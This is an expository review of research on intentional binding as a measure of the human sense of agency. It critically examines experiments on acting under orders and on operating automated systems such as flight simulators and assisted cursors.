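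This is also hard for the causal account to explain, because participants perceived the last random change as close to their key press even though they did not believe they had caused it. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that the brain perceives events as closer together in time when they seem to belong to one episode, whether or not one caused the other. The rating of 26 was still above zero, though, and the key press did in fact trigger the last change. Binding still did not differ among the ten people with the lowest ratings in the control condition, but the evidence for this was weak because the group was so small.

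Gutzeit and colleagues' results come from interval reproduction and may not hold for the clock method, which they think measures binding better. But the clock method is also confounded, because participants deal with two events when a tone follows their key press and only one in the baseline block, and both the number of events and task demands can alter how time feels. Gutzeit and colleagues also describe an experiment by Schwarz and Weller, who made the clock hand change colour at a moment unrelated to the task. The change shifted people's judgements of when other events happened towards it. When it came before the key press or after the tone, the two events seemed further apart than they were.

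Binding and ratings also diverged in virtual reality. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026), participants either pressed a button themselves or had an experimenter press their finger down on it, and a virtual bulb lit up 200, 400 or 600 ms later. After every trial they chose an interval from five options and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they had caused the light. One group of 35 had a virtual body whose hands stayed still. A second group of 35 had a virtual body that copied their movements, and got used to it in front of a virtual mirror.

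Both groups gave much higher ratings to their own presses than to the experimenter's, but binding was far less consistent. With the still hands, people did not perceive shorter intervals after their own presses than after the experimenter's at any delay, and at 400 and 600 ms they perceived longer ones. With the moving hands, the intervals after their own presses seemed shorter at 200 ms, no different at 400 ms and longer at 600 ms. Mariano and colleagues calculated twelve correlations between ratings and time estimates across the two groups, and the only significant one was that people with stronger binding for their own presses at 200 ms with the moving hands gave those presses higher ratings.

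Mariano and colleagues take the results to mean that people with still virtual hands had an explicit sense of agency but not an implicit one. That conclusion depends on the assumption that binding measures implicit agency. If it does not, the results show only that time estimates depend on the delay and on what the virtual body does, and that people know who pressed the button.

Defenders of binding usually argue that it should differ from ratings because binding tracks the feeling of agency and ratings track the judgement of it. This is a fair reason not to expect a perfect correlation, but it also means that a disagreement between the two measures can never count against binding. The claim that binding tracks the feeling therefore needs other evidence. Mariano and colleagues list some, including that binding is abnormal in people with schizophrenia who have delusions of control. But these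 patients also predict the results of their actions poorly, so their abnormal binding could reflect poor prediction as easily as a disturbed feeling of agency.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency* that binding mainly reflects how predictable a movement is to the person making it. They had people press a button alone, with another person or with a computer, using devices that physically linked the partners' movements. The kind of partner had no overall effect on binding. In pairs of people, those who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and this pattern matched who was leading the movement and who was following. There was no such relationship with a simple computer partner. A leader can presumably predict a shared movement better than a follower and also has more control over it, which may be why binding and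 agency agree in some experiments but not in others. Researchers who study more capable AI partners have also found that agency ratings and binding diverge.

### Reading a difference in binding

Binding effects are often small, and their size depends heavily on the comparison. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a review by Tanaka and others (2019) that put the average effect in interval-estimation studies at about 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Gutzeit and colleagues also counted ten studies, including Berberian and colleagues' flight simulation, that used interval estimates and a control condition in which participants did not act. A difference from such a control is weak evidence about agency, because movement alone could have produced it.

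Suzuki and colleagues ask anyone who links binding to agency to show an effect beyond what causal binding alone would produce. In practice, the participant should make the same kind of movement in both of the conditions being compared, know equally well when it will happen, and have equally good reason to think that it caused the outcome.

If the conditions match on all three, a difference in binding is evidence that whatever else the researcher varied, such as an instruction, changed how closely participants connected the outcome with their own action. A weaker sense of agency is then a reasonable explanation, and a better one if their ratings also fell. The main alternative is distraction, since an order or an on-screen alert may draw people's attention away much as the colour change on the clock did. If the conditions do not match, the difference shows only that people perceived the action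 and the outcome as closer together in one of them, perhaps because they could see that the key worked or knew when it would go down.

The invented participant estimated a 500 ms delay at 400 ms after a free press, 440 ms after an instructed press and 470 ms when the experimenter pushed her finger down. Subtracting each of the first two estimates from the third gives binding scores of 70 and 30 ms. Neither score is a measure of agency, because both depend on the comparison with the push, which she may not have been able to predict. The 40 ms difference between the free and instructed presses is more informative, because she moved her own finger and set off the tone both times.

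Binding depends on a person's beliefs about causation as well as on how the experimenter wired the key. It weakened when people wrongly thought a partner had caused the tone, and an order might likewise lead someone to see the person who gave it as the real cause. A defender of the causal account would say the order had weakened a perceived causal link, while a defender of the agency account would say it had weakened the sense of agency. For the official typing a dictated order, the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

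With automation, the conditions often cannot be matched for how much the operator contributes, because her key press does less to produce the result as the machine performs more steps. Weaker binding may then reflect an accurate perception that she contributed less.

Finding no difference in binding is even less informative. In separate experiments by Suzuki, Gutzeit and Mariano, participants reported clear differences in agency or responsibility while binding stayed the same or even changed in the opposite direction. So equal binding under orders and under free choice would not show that the order had left the sense of agency intact.

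## Acting under orders

Comparing free with instructed key presses avoids the main objections to measuring agency by binding, as long as nothing else differs. The psychologist Emilie Caspar and various colleagues have run most of these experiments. They call the trials with orders "coercive". In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) explain that research ethics rules out force and threats, so they use the word for experiments in which people obey orders to hurt someone.

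### Orders to take money or give shocks

In the first experiment, which Caspar and colleagues published in 2016, 60 female students took part in pairs of strangers. Each pair sat face to face with a keyboard between them, one as the "agent" and the other as the "victim", and swapped roles halfway through. In one group, the agent could press F to take 5 pence from the victim or H to take nothing. In a smaller group, F gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent 5 pence. Either key set off the same tone, and the agent estimated the delay between the key press and the tone.

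Each agent went through four conditions of 60 trials:

- **Free choice:** the experimenters told the agent that the decision was entirely hers, and looked elsewhere while she made it.
- **Coerced:** an experimenter stood beside the agent, watched her, and told her before each trial whether to do the harm.
- **Active control:** the agent pressed the space bar whenever she liked, with no money or shock at stake.
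- **Passive control:** the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the space bar.

When free to choose, agents took money on an average of 34 of 60 trials and gave shocks on 31, though some never took money and others did harm on every trial.

Agents estimated the delay at 437 ms on average when they followed orders and 370 ms when they chose freely. The 67 ms gap was about the same for money and for shocks. It did not depend on whether the agent did any harm on a given trial, and it was unchanged after adjusting for the number of harmful acts each person had chosen or been ordered to commit. An order to leave the victim alone therefore seems to weaken binding about as much as an order to hurt her, so guilt about the result is a poor explanation for the gap. If the same is true of the benefits official, an order to continue the payments would weaken her sense of agency as much as an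 order to end them. The effect of orders was only weakly related to personality and empathy.

The second experiment used shocks only, with electrodes on the agents' scalps, and 20 women remained in the analysis. They estimated the delay at 424.5 ms under orders and 366 ms when free. Their ratings of responsibility at the end also differed between the conditions:

| Condition | Average responsibility |
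|---|---|
| Free choice | 86.85% |
| Active control | 56.15% |
| Coerced | 34.80% |
| Passive control | 17.92% |

The N1, the brain's early response to the tone, was also smaller under orders, at −8.15 microvolts against −10.70 when agents chose freely.

All three measures moved in the expected direction. Caspar and colleagues also suggested that people experience ordered actions in some ways as if they were passive, because estimates in the coerced condition did not differ significantly from those in the passive control. The ratings do not support this, since participants felt about twice as responsible when they obeyed as when someone pushed their finger. The comparison of estimates is also weak evidence, because participants could not predict the push. The N1 was significantly smaller under orders than after a push, so if it measured agency, people would have less agency when obeying than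 when someone moved their finger. A simpler explanation is that the experimenter at the agent's shoulder distracted the agent.

### The same test without the experimenter

The 2016 design had three weaknesses that could have produced part of the gap. The free trials always came before the ordered ones, so if people's estimates grew longer during the session, the increase would look like an effect of orders. The experimenter stood over the agent in one condition and ignored her in the other. The participants also swapped roles, so some agents had already been victims. Those who had received more shocks went on to give more, so their "free" choices may have been partly revenge.

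In *Obedience induces agentic shifts*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the money version with all three features changed. They tested people in the Netherlands through online meetings during the pandemic, and 42 remained in the analysis. Participants were always agents, and the person whose money they could take was a stand-in for a real participant. Half began with the free trials and half with the ordered ones. The experimenter left the meeting, and a recorded male voice gave the orders in Dutch, "Take the money!" or "Do not take the money!"

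The average estimate was 369.75 ms under orders and 348.45 ms when participants chose freely. This 21 ms gap is in the same direction as the 2016 gap and about a third of its size. The order of the two blocks did not affect the gap, so drift over the session cannot fully explain the earlier result. Participants rated their autonomy at 2.50 out of 9 under orders and 6.00 when choosing freely.

Caspar and colleagues had put the free trials first because they feared that taking orders would change how people chose afterwards. Akyüz and colleagues found that it did. Participants who started with free choice took money on 36 per cent of their free trials, compared with 14 per cent for those who started with orders. The second group also rated their autonomy on the free trials lower, at 4.85 against 7.04, but this difference did not appear in their time estimates.

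The smaller gap has several possible explanations. The experimenter may have influenced participants in 2016, a recording may affect people less than a person in the room does, or people at home may simply give noisier estimates. Participants may also have doubted that a real person was losing money, which Akyüz and colleagues did not ask about. Those who doubted it had little reason to care which key they pressed, whether they were choosing freely or following orders.

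The ordered trials also removed the option to disobey, because only the key the voice named worked. Milgram's volunteers could stop, and many did. The 21 ms result is therefore better evidence about having no choice than about obedience.

### Does agency pass to the person who gives the order?

Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible for the orders they carry out. If so, the person in charge might gain the sense of agency they lose. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the coerced condition, the commander stood beside the agent and told her on each trial whether to give the victim a shock, and both earned 5 cents for each shock. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided and the commander only watched. Agent and commander both estimated the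 delay between the agent's key press and the tone that followed.

Agents estimated the interval at 487 ms under orders and 437 ms when free, which repeats the earlier result. Commanders estimated it at 477 ms when they gave the orders and 475 ms when they watched, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, evidence that giving orders made no difference to their estimates. Yet the women rated their responsibility at 81.5 per cent as commanders, close to the 89 per cent they reported as free agents and well above the 41 per cent they reported as agents under orders. Caspar and colleagues called the result "socially pessimistic" because neither woman seemed to feel agency for the shock on the implicit measure.

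This conclusion is doubtful for the commander, because she was judging the delay after somebody else's key press, and binding seems to depend heavily on moving one's own hand. Caspar and colleagues recognised this and ran a second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, in which the commander pressed a key of her own to send her order to the agent's screen. She then estimated the time from her key press to the tone. Her estimates were still no more accurate in one condition than in another. But this interval included the agent's reaction time, so it was longer and less regular than the ones agents judged. Caspar and colleagues think this does not matter much, because other researchers have found binding at delays of up to four seconds.

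The ratings from the second experiment look much more like a transfer. When the agent had to obey, the women rated their responsibility at 37 per cent as agents and 90 as commanders. When the agent was free to ignore the instruction, the figures were 83 and 42. The two add up to 127 in one case and 125 in the other, so the commander took on almost exactly what the agent gave up. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders gave themselves high ratings because they knew they ought to feel responsible. The commanders may also have been right, since a woman who decides whether somebody gets a shock is responsible for it, however long the delay seems to her. If binding depends on who moves and the ratings depend on who decides, the two measures will agree about a free agent but disagree about a commander.

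The number of shocks depended on whether the victim could tell who had decided to give them. In the first experiment, everyone knew whose decision each shock was, and women gave slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than as free agents (29.2). In the second, the victim could not see whether the agent was following the commander's instruction or ignoring it, and women gave more shocks as free agents (36.3) than as commanders (31.3). Caspar and colleagues did not predict this, and speculate that agents hid behind the commander's instruction, knowing that the victim could not tell. An official could hide in the same way behind a letter that shows a family only the name of her office, without feeling any less that the decision was hers.

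### Soldiers and officers

Soldiers take orders every day, which might either protect their sense of agency from the effect of orders or gradually reduce it. In the 2020 study, Caspar and colleagues used the version of the task with shocks to compare 38 first-year officer cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium with 39 civilian students, all men. A captain in uniform gave the orders to half of each group, and a scientist in ordinary clothes gave them to the other half.

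To allow for differences in how people guess times, they converted each estimate into a z-score, its distance from that person's average measured in that person's standard deviations. A lower score means a shorter estimate, which is usually read as more agency. Civilians averaged −0.168 when free and +0.106 under orders, the usual effect. The cadets' scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and their average when free was −0.026. In a second study, 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years, showed the same effect as the civilians. A new group of 28 junior cadets did not, and neither did 27 privates who had served about as long as the senior cadets.

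Caspar and colleagues infer that life in a strict hierarchy lowers the sense of agency even when a person is free to choose, and that officer training, which stresses accountability, restores it. The data allow other readings. Subtracting each man's average removes whatever all his trials have in common, so z-scores cannot show that cadets felt less agency overall. They show that the cadets' free trials stood out less from the rest, which would also happen if orders affected them less. Caspar and colleagues also tested the first group of cadets at the very beginning of their training, when army life had had little time to change them. They found no sign that personality explained the difference. However, the junior cadets who later left the army had shown more agency than those who stayed, so the difference may depend on who stays as well as on what the army does to them. Caspar and colleagues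 call their conclusions tentative because the study compared different men at one point in time.

The N1 did not follow the time estimates. Each of the four groups showed a different combination:

| Group | Binding weaker under orders? | N1 smaller under orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Yes | Yes |
| Junior cadets | No | Yes |
| Senior cadets | Yes | No |
| Privates | No | No |

If weaker binding and a smaller N1 were both signs of a weaker sense of agency, they should mostly occur together. Used separately, the two measures would give different accounts of which soldiers are affected by orders.

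A later comparison is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. Caspar and three colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of civilians and officer cadets while they made free and ordered choices, as agents and as commanders. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?*, there were 24 civilians and 19 cadets. Lehmann writes in *Discover* magazine that orders lowered the civilians' sense of agency just as much as the soldiers'. The groups are small and the studies disagree, so it is too early to say whether military training protects or erodes the sense of agency.

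### People whose sense of agency survives orders

People differ widely in how much their sense of agency falls under orders. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, looked for brain activity that distinguishes people whose sense of agency falls under orders from people in whom it does not. The agent lay in a scanner and watched the victim's hand on a live video. Before each trial, a voice said "Give a shock", "Don't give a shock" or "You can decide". Participants did not know that the voice was a recording. The screen showed which button did what only after the instruction, and the sides changed at random, so agents could not prepare a movement while listening. Both buttons always worked.

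In these closely matched conditions, orders had no average effect on binding in the scanner. The 25 people there underestimated the delay by 72.6 ms when they chose freely and by 74.0 ms under orders. Their partners, who did the task outside the scanner, underestimated it by 191.9 ms when they chose freely and by 176.1 ms under orders, a small effect that was significant only on a one-sided test. Orders still lowered ratings of responsibility in the scanner from 855 to 316 in arbitrary units. Caspar and colleagues suggest that orders influenced people less there because the experimenter was in another room. They note that people disobeyed more often when Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

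Participants whose binding fell less under orders showed relatively more activity when obeying in the medial frontal gyrus, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. So did participants whose ratings of responsibility fell less. Earlier studies have linked this region to resolving conflicts between plans of action and to stopping a planned action. Caspar and colleagues think that some people obey while still trying to act of their own accord, and that the activity reflects this conflict.

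This idea is plausible, but its support is modest. Each person's score is the difference between two averages of at most 48 estimates, and a participant's errors typically varied by about 155 ms from trial to trial. Chance alone could spread the scores by up to about 32 ms, and the observed spread was 49 ms. Some of the people whose sense of agency seemed to survive may only have guessed differently in the two conditions. The activity could also result from feeling responsible rather than cause it. A strong sense of agency under orders did not mean resistance either, as participants disobeyed on an average of only 1.4 of 48 trials.

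Setting the experiments side by side shows how the effect on time estimates varies:

| Experiment | Source of the orders | People | Extra estimated delay under orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first | Experimenter beside the agent | 58 | 67 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second | Experimenter beside the agent | 20 | 58 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first | Fellow participant, aloud | 35 | 50 ms |
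| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, second | Fellow participant, on screen | 31 | 41 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | Recorded voice, online | 42 | 21 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | Recorded voice | 25 | 16 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | Recorded voice | 25 | −1 ms |

Orders from someone in the room lengthened the estimates by 41 to 67 ms, while recorded orders lengthened them by at most 21 ms. The experiments differ in many other ways, and none compared live and recorded orders directly. But the pattern suggests that another person's presence either accounts for much of the effect or biased the early results. In either case, the 2016 figures are too high for an official who receives her instructions through a computer.

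### Authority or loss of choice

An order comes from someone with authority and takes away the recipient's choice of what to do. Milgram's agentic state depends on that authority.

The experiments give little support to the idea that authority causes the effect. The commanders in 2018 were fellow students who got the role because of where they sat, and who would soon be victims themselves. Their orders still lengthened the agents' estimates by 50 ms. In 2020, orders from a captain in uniform had no more effect than orders from a scientist, on either cadets or civilians. These results don't rule out authority altogether, because the experimenter had told the agents to obey the commander. But if the commander's rank mattered much, the difference should have appeared in these comparisons.

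In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) studied the effect of choice without ordering anyone to hurt someone. The 23 participants in the analysis watched a clock while pressing a key on a seven-button pad. Whichever button they pressed, the same tone followed 200 ms later. They could press only the middle button in one condition, any of three in another, and any of the seven in the last. The shifts in the perceived times of the key press and the tone add up to binding of about 12 ms with one button, 30 ms with three and 67 ms with seven.

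The evidence that binding increases steadily with the number of buttons is weaker than it looks. On overall binding, only the difference between seven buttons and one was significant, and on a one-tailed test. The average error for a key press followed by a tone hardly changed, at −13, −13 and −11 ms for one, three and seven buttons. The baseline, the error for a key press with no tone, varied much more, at −36, −19 and −58 ms. Most of the advantage of seven buttons over three therefore comes from the baseline. Judgements of the tone are more informative. The tone's perceived time shifted towards the press by 24 ms with three buttons and 20 ms with seven, and 11 ms away from it with one. This suggests that having a choice matters more than the number of options.

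Other experiments found similar effects without an order to harm. Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, compared an instructed key press with a free choice among two, three or four keys, and found that choice affected both binding and ratings of control. Borhani and colleagues varied choice and movement separately in their experiment with painful heat, and also found stronger binding when people chose the action themselves than when they followed an instruction.

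The main evidence against this explanation comes from Utrecht. In *Intentional action and limitation of personal autonomy*, Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with the clock method, giving participants no, partial or full autonomy. Restricting which action participants took and when they took it did not change binding, but it significantly lowered the control they reported. A Utrecht doctoral thesis, *On how we experience ourselves as intentional agents* (2021), concludes that binding requires only that people start their own movements. That would explain why binding never disappears under orders, since people still move their own fingers, but not why it shrinks in some experiments and stays the same in others.

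Results are more consistent when participants are asked directly about their agency. Weller (2020) notes that most studies find higher explicit judgements of agency when people can choose freely among several actions. In every experiment on orders described here that asked about responsibility or autonomy, participants also gave much lower ratings when they obeyed. There is therefore good support for the claim that following orders lowers the judgement of agency, but weaker support for the claim that it lowers the feeling of agency.

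Caspar and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that the number of options cannot fully explain the effect of orders on agency, because all their groups had the same two keys but only civilians and senior cadets showed the effect. This would count against a purely mechanical account in which fewer options always mean less agency. But it fits an account in which people differ in how much losing a choice matters to them, and men who expect to be told what to do may mind it less.

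The second experiment of 2018 separates an instruction from a command more cleanly than any of these. In all conditions, agents read an instruction on their screen before pressing a key. They estimated the delay at 372 ms on average when they were free to ignore the instruction and 413 ms when they had to follow it. Merely receiving an instruction therefore does not explain the effect.

In a further condition, the computer decided at random whether the instruction on the screen matched the commander's choice. Everyone knew this, so the agent could not tell from the instruction what the commander wanted, but she still had to follow it. Agents' average interval estimate was 411 ms and they rated their responsibility at 36 per cent, against 413 ms and 37 per cent when the order was really the commander's. Random instructions therefore reduced binding and felt responsibility about as much as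 a person's orders did. Caspar and colleagues included the condition to see whether unpredictable outcomes would weaken agency further, and with about 30 participants they could have missed a small difference. But it is the closest these experiments come to testing authority with the loss of choice held constant, and it showed no added effect of authority.

If the reduced sense of agency comes mostly from loss of choice, these experiments reveal less about Milgram's agentic state than their titles suggest, because a person can lose a choice without coming to see herself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes. The official's sense of agency would then depend on whether she may decline. When agents were free to ignore the instruction, they disobeyed it on about a third of trials, and their estimates were on the whole no shorter when they disobeyed than when they complied. Their sense of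 agency was stronger when they were allowed to refuse, whether or not they did.

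## Operating automated systems

An order takes a choice away from someone who still does the work, whereas an automated system can take over the choice, the work or both, a little at a time. Its effect on the operator's sense of agency may therefore depend on which parts of the task it performs.

### Levels of automation

Engineers describe a level of automation by dividing a task into steps and listing the ones that the machine performs. Berberian and colleagues used four steps in their flight simulation. When another aircraft lay on the flight path, someone or something had to detect the conflict, decide on a new heading, implement the decision by setting the heading on the autopilot with a scroll wheel, and engage it by pressing a button. The aircraft did not turn until the new heading was engaged. The experiment compared four levels:

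| Level | Detecting | Deciding | Implementing | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Human | Human | Human |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Machine | Human | Human |
| Engage-only | Machine | Machine | Machine | Human |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Even under full operator control, the machine detected the conflict and drew a red circle around the other aircraft. When the decision was automated, the display also showed a heading that would avoid the conflict, which the participant dialled in and engaged.

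At the engage-only level, the machine chose the heading and set it on the autopilot, and the participant's only task was to press the button that engaged it. The aircraft stayed on its old course until she did. Of the four levels, this is the closest to the official's "approve" button. With full automation, the machine also engaged the heading, and the participant only watched.

### The flight simulation

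The thirteen participants all came from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory where most of the researchers worked. Each completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. Engaging a heading turned on a green light and played a short sound. A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated that delay. Participants also rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre, once for each level.

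Time estimates lengthened and ratings of causation fell with every step the machine took over, and each change was statistically significant. Berberian and colleagues concluded that people's sense of agency declines gradually as automation increases, and that binding can detect the decline in a realistic task.

The agreement between the two measures is less impressive than it looks. For each participant, the researchers correlated the four average estimates with the four ratings, and the correlation averaged −0.84. But any two measures that change steadily across the same four levels will correlate strongly, whatever the reason for each change. The figure also does not show that the participants whose estimates lengthened most were the ones who felt they had caused least. The ratings are unsurprising, because participants did cause less of the manoeuvre as the machine did more.

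The estimates at full automation have a different problem, because nobody pressed a button and participants judged the delay from the green light and sound. Kong and colleagues found that intervals tend to seem longer when they begin with an outside event than when they begin with a movement, so some of the increase at full automation may come from the missing movement.

The other three levels make a fairer comparison, because the participant pressed the same button and got the same light, sound and kind of message each time. Estimates lengthened from full operator control to automatic decision, where the participant no longer chooses the heading. This fits the loss-of-choice explanation of orders. But estimates lengthened again from automatic decision to engage-only, where the only further change is that she no longer dials in the heading the machine picked. Loss of choice therefore can't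 be the whole explanation, and Berberian and colleagues suggest that planning an action and carrying it out both add to the sense of agency.

The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the result as a weaker perception of the causal link between an action and its effect. This more cautious reading fits the engage-only level well, since pressing a button to carry out someone else's plan contributes less to the effect than pressing it to complete one's own.

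Participants may instead have given shorter time estimates at the less automated levels simply because they were busier, with neither agency nor causation involved. A participant who has just worked out a heading and dialled it in may still be wondering whether it will work, and people absorbed in something often notice less of the time that passes. The experiment did not separate how much participants did from how occupied they were.

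Automation significantly affected estimates at delays of 1,500 and 2,250 ms but not at the shortest delay, 750 ms. With the clock method, by contrast, binding is strongest at short delays. Berberian and colleagues propose that binding operates in a "window of opportunity" that depends on how long a task's effects normally take. They compare it to the way rats learn to avoid food that made them ill, which works best when the illness comes after about the time that digestion takes. The effect at 750 ms may also have been too small to detect. There were few estimates at each delay, and the researchers report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so a weaker effect that met the usual 0.05 threshold would have counted as no effect.

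The size of the effect is also uncertain because the experiment had only thirteen participants, and small samples tend to produce significant results only when they overstate the effect. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people's estimates and ratings change between full control and engage-only, but it cannot show how much of that change an ordinary operator would experience.

### Help with part of the task

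In the flight simulation, the machine took over making the decision before it took over carrying it out. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues left the decision to the person and varied only how much the computer helped carry it out. Twenty-four people moved a mouse pointer from the middle of the screen to whichever of two targets they chose and clicked on it. A program pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. At the mild and medium settings, it did so only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high setting, the pointer shot to the target as soon as it left the start area, even if the person had stopped moving the mouse.

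A beep followed 150, 400 or 700 ms after the person hit the target, and participants estimated the delay on 36 trials at each setting. On average, they underestimated it by 17 ms with no help and 16 ms with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 ms with medium help and 5 ms with high help. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual loss of agency but found a single drop between mild and medium help. They suggest that computers may be able to help people up to a "tipping point" without weakening their sense of agency.

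The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The test across all four settings only just reached significance, and the step of 26 ms is small compared with the differences between participants, whose average errors had a standard deviation of about 80 ms. The experiment also had only two settings on each side of the step, so a steady decline with some noise could produce a similar pattern. But participants' comments after each block suggest that they noticed even mild help. If so, merely knowing that a computer was helping did not lengthen their estimates.

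In another experiment in the same paper, 18 people set off a beep either by pressing a key or by tapping their own forearm. Binding, measured with the clock, was 43 ms for the key and 109 ms for the arm. Participants had full control in both cases, which suggests that the way an action feels can change binding. So a difference in binding between two interfaces is weak evidence that one of them gives the user more control.

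In *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) varied who started the action. The 180 students, who took part online, were in three groups. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, another pressed it after the computer alerted them, and the third left the computer to act. A tone followed after 1,250 to 2,250 ms, and the students reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar to mark its start and end. They also had to remember either two or eight letters throughout each trial.

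| Who started the action | Average error in the reproduced delay |
|---|---|
| The person, freely | −29 ms |
| The person, after an alert | +31 ms |
| The computer | +84 ms |

Errors for people who acted after an alert fell between those in the other two conditions, and Zanatto and colleagues call this a "residual" sense of agency. The alert did not change which key people pressed or specify exactly when to press it, so even a small intrusion seems to have had an effect. However, an alert is also a distraction. The memory task made a difference only in this condition, where the average error was 2 ms with two letters to remember and 61 ms with eight. Perhaps people following a prompt have less attention to spare for their own action. The extra load lengthened the reproduced delay, which is some evidence against the idea that being busy always makes intervals seem shorter.

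The same three researchers used shorter delays, of 500 to 1,500 ms, in *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021). Binding was again strongest when the computer intervened least, and it was also stronger with the lighter memory task. The results of the two studies agree more clearly about automation than about workload.

Zanatto and colleagues recommend, based on the first study, that a system give its instructions about two seconds before the operator has to act. The experiment does not support this advice, because they varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not the time between the alert and the key press.

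### Continuous control

When a person and a machine share one continuous movement, the sense of agency does not fall steadily as automation rises. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, ran two experiments with 30 people in each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. The computer corrected the cursor according to the level of automation, *a*:

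displayed error = (1 − *a*) × actual error

If a participant's joystick put the cursor 100 pixels off centre, the cursor appeared 67 pixels off at 33 per cent automation and 10 pixels off at 90 per cent. At full automation it stayed on the centre whatever the participant did. In some trials the automation level *a* was negative, so the computer made the error worse. At −33 per cent, the cursor appeared 133 pixels off.

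The researchers did not tell participants about any of this. They hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that nobody would see it move by itself, and hid it again if a participant left the joystick still for more than a second. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed.

In the first experiment, people felt more in control at 33 per cent automation than with no automation. Their ratings were about the same at 66 per cent and fell below the level for manual control at full automation. The second experiment was designed to find where this drop began. At 80, 85 and 90 per cent, people felt about as much in control as they did without automation, but at 95 per cent they felt less. They rated performance far higher at these levels than without automation, and highest at full automation, so at the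 top levels they thought the tracking had gone very well but felt less in control of it.

Ueda and colleagues explain the pattern by two opposing influences. Success makes people feel more in control, while a mismatch between what they predicted and what they saw makes them feel less so. With moderate help, the mismatch is too small to notice, so success has the greater effect. Near full automation, the mismatch becomes obvious because the cursor goes where it should even when the hand does not. The researchers warn that the turning point may differ for other tasks. It might come later on a tanker, which responds so slowly that the person steering has little idea what to expect.

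The 90 per cent figure should not be applied to the flight simulation either, because it is the share of tracking error that the computer removed rather than the share of steps it performed. Participants also moved the joystick the whole time, whereas an engage-only operator presses once.

Other experiments also suggest that success can affect the sense of agency more than how closely a machine follows commands. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a study by Wen and colleagues in which people moved a dot to a goal by pressing keys. When the computer ignored their wrong key presses, they reached the goal more efficiently and felt more in control than when it carried out every command. In a similar experiment, participants felt more in control even though the researchers had told them about the help beforehand.

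Success may protect the sense of agency even without continuous control. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick and then pulled a trigger. When they missed, intentional binding, an implicit measure of agency, weakened as the computer took over more of the aiming. Binding did not show this pattern when they hit the target. Most of the evidence, however, consists of ratings of control, which may partly reflect how pleased someone is with the result.

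Assistance can reduce the sense of agency in continuous tasks. Pagliari and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which drivers felt less agency with assistance than when driving manually. They also describe a semi-automatic system that kept operators' sense of agency close to its manual level when it helped with the path of a movement, but greatly reduced it when it helped them directly to the goal. This suggests that people keep more of their sense of agency when a system helps with how they do something than when it produces the result for them. That would explain why the cursor experiments and the flight simulation disagree, since the machine in the simulation took over the choice of heading first.

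### Restoring the sense of agency

Giving operators more to do is one way to restore their sense of agency, but it gives up some of the benefit of automation. In two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) instead told operators what the system was about to do. Their paper, *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, reports that these messages improved operators' performance and made them more willing to accept the system. Pagliari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the experiments, report that the messages also increased operators' sense of control.

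In Wegner's theory, a thought just before an event helps make the event feel like one's own doing. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) report in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, a review of automation research, that volunteers in Wegner's experiment with another person's hands felt agency when the instructions came before the movements but not when they came after. A message from an autopilot might work the same way, by giving the operator the thought of a turn before the aircraft makes it.

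An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found no such benefit. Participants supervised a semi-automatic robot in a video game and could correct its speed or direction as it moved past obstacles to a target. The researchers varied how much authority participants had, how long the robot took to respond, and whether the screen showed the automation's commands. Participants' sense of control depended on their authority and on how well the game went, but showing the commands made no difference. Participants may have seen each command only when the robot was already carrying it out, which could explain this result. The review describes the experiment as preliminary, so the two experiments' results may also differ by chance.

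Explanations seem to help too. *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* reports that people who were given more information about a system's decision had a stronger sense of agency, more confidence in the decision and better results. A system that reduced the mental effort of deciding had the same effects. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that automating decisions always weakens agency.

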